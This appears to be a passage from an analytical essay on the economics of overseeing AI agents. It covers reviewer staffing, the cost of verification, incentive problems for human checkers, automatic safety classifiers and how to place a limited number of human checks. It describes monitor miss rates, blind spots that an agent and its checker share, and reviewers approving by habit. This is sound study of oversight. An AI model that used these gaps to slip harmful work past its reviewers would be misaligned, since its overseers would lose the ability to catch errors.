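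| Task length | Reviewers | Runs reviewed | Harmful runs stopped, 80% catch rate | Harmful runs stopped, 13.6% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 25 | 100% | 80% | 13.6% |
| 16 hours | 200 | 100% | 80% | 13.6% |
| 16 hours | 25 | 12.5% | 10% | 1.7% |

The 25 reviewers could instead spend 12 minutes on every 16-hour run. This would be better than carefully checking one run in eight if the quick check caught more than 10 percent of harmful runs. Twelve minutes may be enough to notice a deleted database, but probably not a subtle error in a financial model.

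The 10 percent ratio is also an assumption. Experts grading a GDPval task for the first time took about 27 percent as long as a professional took to do the work. At that ratio, the 16-hour tasks would need 540 reviewers. Sumner supervised the Bun rewrite in roughly 2 percent of the time he thought engineers would have needed to do it, and at that ratio the tasks would need about 40 reviewers. The original 25 could review every run only if the ratio fell to 1.25 percent.

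Longer tasks don't add review hours if they only replace several short ones. If each 16-hour task replaced eight 2-hour tasks, the agents would complete 125 runs a day and 25 reviewers would still be enough. The company in the example needs more reviewers because its agents do eight times as much work in total.

### Cheap work and expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of having a machine do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. In their model, the cost of automating a task is

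c_A = D / (K × (A + P))

where D is the task's complexity, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is private data, such as a company's records of unusual cases. Doubling the computing power halves this cost. The cost of verifying the result is

c_H = w × f / S

where w is the verifier's wage, S is their experience, and f is the time until the outcome reveals whether the work was right. More computing power doesn't reduce this cost. More experience does, but experienced people also charge more. If an expert has twice a colleague's experience and three times the wage, verification by the expert costs 50 percent more.

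The waiting time f is different from t, the time a person spends on a review. A programmer learns within seconds whether code compiles, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a company was worth buying. Catalini and colleagues count the wait as a cost because the verifier is responsible for any undetected error. A long-term decision can therefore have a high verification cost even if reading the proposal takes only an hour.

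Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall in what they call the "Runaway Risk Zone." A company may still profit from automating them if other people bear most of the harm. In the example above, reviewing a 16-hour run costs $160 at a wage of $100 an hour. Suppose one run in 1,000 causes harm that costs the company $50,000 and everyone else $1 million. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of harmful runs saves the company an average of $40 per run, which is less than the review costs, so the company skips it. Counting everyone's losses, the review would have saved an average of $840 per run.

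Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI* that Catalini compared the danger to the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading systems failed in ways that people didn't fully understand at the time.

Anthropic's engineers fit this picture of cheap execution and scarce verification, since their agents write ten times more in a week than anyone could read. But the claim that verification depends on human time is partly true by definition. Once software can do a check, such as running tests, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution instead of verification. The practical question is how much checking is left for people, and the Bun rewrite suggests it can be fairly little for a well-tested program.

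Human checking also produces data for automating later checks. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse", because experts who correct an AI system help train their own replacement. In an oversight budget, this process saves time because the hours spent on early checks are amortized over the later checks they help automate.

### Does human effort grow with the task?

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that human effort grows in proportion to a task unless nothing in it is new to the agent. Liang treats a task as a series of E decisions. A fraction ν (nu) are novel, which means that the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. People also spend effort on verification, correction and dividing the task into pieces. The total is

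H = (ν + v + c + d) × E

where v, c and d are the average effort per decision for those three jobs. Doubling the task doubles the human effort unless all four terms in the parentheses are zero. A better agent makes the terms smaller, but the effort still doubles when the task does.

In Liang's simulations, specifying one decision takes one unit of effort. When 30 percent of decisions were novel, a task with 5,000 decisions took about 4,200 units with an ordinary agent. A more capable agent, which made fewer mistakes and caught 80 percent of those it made, reduced that to 1,800. Liang built the assumption that effort grows in proportion to task length into the model, and acknowledges that this part is "essentially bookkeeping." The simulations therefore can't test that assumption, but they do show how large the savings from a more capable agent can be.

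The model has five main assumptions:

- The decisions are independent of one another.
- A constant fraction of them is novel.
- Someone has to inspect the output to verify it.
- The person knows in advance what they want.
- The agent doesn't learn during the task.

The Bun rewrite broke at least two of these. Sumner's translation guide applied to every file, so a single decision could settle thousands of later ones. Much of the verification also came from existing tests. Liang allows for both possibilities but expects that a guide like this would reduce specification effort without stopping it from growing.

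Liang thinks the framework is most likely to fail if agents learn as they work. Suppose the first decision is certain to be novel, the second has a one-half chance, the third a one-third chance, and so on. A task with 1,000 decisions would contain about 7.5 novel ones, and a task with 10,000 would contain only about 9.8. People would still need a way to verify the rest without inspecting a fixed share of it.

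Utah plans to limit review in this way in its pilot of Doctronic's AI system for renewing prescriptions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, and then the AI handles renewals in that class by itself. If we assume 20 classes, doctors would review 5,000 prescriptions whether the system eventually issued 10,000 or 10 million. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* instead describes immediate review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. If each patient had one renewal, the total would be 1,250 reviews.

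Under either description, the plan ends review of ordinary cases even though the AI may still make mistakes. The savings in human time have also been slow to arrive. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, which covers results from the first five months, describes a pilot still in its first phase, with doctors still involved.

Proportional growth also depends on how quickly agents become more reliable. Liang considers a person who checks an agent's work whenever the chance that every step since the last check was correct would otherwise fall below 80 percent. The number of steps between checks is

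k = log 0.8 / log p

where p is the chance that a single step is correct. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right can take 22 steps between checks, and one that gets 99.9 percent right can take 223. A 1,000-step task with the less reliable agent needs about 45 checks, and so does a 10,000-step task with the more reliable one.

The number of checks therefore stays constant if error rates fall as quickly as tasks get longer, but each check now covers ten times as many steps. If the person has to read every step, the reading still grows tenfold. The hours stay constant only if the person can check a longer stretch of work without reading all of it.

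### Paying people to look for rare failures

Knowledge at Wharton describes what business professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the "human-AI contracting paradox". As an AI system becomes more reliable, an employer has to pay more to keep people checking it carefully. The employer can see whether the finished work is correct but not how carefully anyone checked it. When the AI is nearly always right, an employee who approves everything will usually seem to be doing a good job.

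Suppose checking an item carefully takes effort that an employee values at $1, and catches every error. The employer pays a reward R for each correct item, and the AI is wrong with probability p. Checking raises the employee's expected pay by R × p, so R must be at least $1 / p to make the effort worthwhile. The reward must be at least $10 if the AI is wrong once in ten items, and at least $1,000 if it is wrong once in 1,000. An employee who checks everything earns that reward on every item.

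Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay is a linear function of the number of correct items and employees care only about their average income, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1 / p. Under more complicated rules based on accuracy, the payment to the same employees must still grow as p falls, but the proven minimum grows only with log(1 / p). When the error rate falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, 1 / p rises a hundredfold while log(1 / p) only triples. The model doesn't allow fines, which could make mistakes costly to the employee without such large rewards.

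Employers of data labelers have a similar problem. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats preference labeling as a contract in which an AI company can't directly observe how careful its annotators are. The paper therefore links the design of annotators' pay to methods for assessing their labels.

The contracting model may help explain why people did better in Yan's simulation, where actions worth refusing were common, than in Anthropic's experiment, where they were rare. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents another formal model, which similarly predicts that a better algorithm can lead to worse joint decisions because people have less reason to pay attention.

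These models treat inattention as a choice, so they leave out tiredness. They predict that an employee will be equally careful all day if the pay and the danger stay the same. But the catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell as sessions went on. Tiredness may explain this, but some testers may also have been learning how rarely anything went wrong.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a known share of the work and paying a bonus for each one an employee corrects. In the $1 example, planting errors in 5 percent of items would require a $20 bonus, so an employee who checked everything would earn an average of $1 per item, however reliable the AI was. This works only if the planted errors look like real ones. Otherwise, employees could learn to recognize them and ignore everything else.

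Companies may choose not to pay for vigilance. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they can rationally delay adopting an AI system, accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The article recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know which tasks to check.

### Better models and automatic checkers

As failures become rarer, they are harder to watch for, but people also have less to correct. Anthropic's employees intervened less often per session in late 2025, so they could run 64 percent more sessions with the same total number of interventions.

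Robotaxis show a much larger change. According to a commentary published by Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, a rule they have since loosened. A fleet the size of Waymo's would have needed 1,000 operators on duty under that rule, but Waymo has about 70. Some of the difference comes from the regulators' caution, so it doesn't measure how much better the cars have become.

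Automatic checkers can improve too. To find weaknesses in auto mode, Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into records of coding work. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the computer systems it was protecting, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent on attacks that included ones Anthropic had never seen. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so ordinary mistakes could be easier to catch.

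Catalini and colleagues warn that a model and its automatic checker may have the same blind spots. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one run out of 100. If the checker misses 10 percent of those mistakes, one gets through in every 1,000 runs. If the checker shares the agent's blind spots and misses 60 percent, six get through. Adding another copy of the same checker would help very little.

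In their model, they assume that these shared errors do a lot of damage, but they don't measure how common the errors are. Anthropic's approval experiment doesn't measure this either, because the dangerous commands were planted rather than the agent's own mistakes. A better test would compare how often people and other models catch mistakes that an agent made and failed to notice.

### Where to place a fixed number of checks

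The company with 25 reviewers and 1,000 long runs a day can carefully review 125 of them. If it chooses those runs at random and reviewers catch 80 percent of the harmful runs they see, they stop 10 percent of all harmful runs. If an automatic monitor ranks the runs and half of the harmful ones are in its top 125, the same reviewers can stop 40 percent.

A company that wants to measure its AI system's average performance should place its checks differently. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, studied how to divide a limited number of human answers among many questions for which an AI has already made predictions. The best number for each question is proportional to

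√(w × A / c)

where w is the question's importance, A is the variation in human answers that the AI's predictions don't explain, and c is the cost of one human answer. A question with four times as much unexplained variation should get twice as many answers, and one whose answers cost four times as much should get half as many. In a real survey with 68 questions, A ranged from 0.024 to 0.239. The hardest question therefore needed about three times as many human answers as the easiest, if they were equally important and cost the same.

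A company usually doesn't know A in advance, so Ye and colleagues' method estimates it while spending the budget. Each human answer improves the estimate for that question and shows how far off the AI's prediction was. The software then requests the next answer on the question where an answer could plausibly reduce the error most for its cost.

In simulations, this method needed up to 22.7 percent fewer human answers than dividing the budget equally. In the real survey, it needed up to 4.5 percent fewer. On a team of 25, savings of that size would free almost six people in the first case and about one in the second. Either would be useful, but both are far too small to offset an eightfold increase in the work.

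The square-root rule also works poorly for rare disasters. If the AI's predictions are almost always right, A is small and the rule assigns few checks, even if one failure could be catastrophic. The company could correct this by making w very large, but it would first have to recognize the danger.

Choosing the right items won't help much if reviewers don't look at them carefully, so Yin and colleagues split one budget between planted errors and the real items most worth checking.

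### Four responses to a shortage

When checking required more attention than people could give, the companies and users in these cases checked only a sample of the work, automated the checks, approved by habit, or made the system stop and wait.

Nolla's plan relies on sampling once its early stages are over, which keeps the workload predictable but can leave rare errors unnoticed.

Developers replaced human labelers with reward models, the human overseer in Pong with a classifier, and most approval prompts with auto mode. Automating the checks saves the most human time per decision, though people still have to test the systems that do the checking.

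Many Claude Code users probably approved prompts by habit, which can't be seen in a log of approvals. Users' decisions to turn the prompts off are more accurate evidence. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

Stopping to wait for approval prevents unapproved actions, but the delay can also cause harm, as it did during San Francisco's power cut. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. A coding agent that stops before deleting a folder usually only delays its user, but one that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records could leave them unusable until someone answers.
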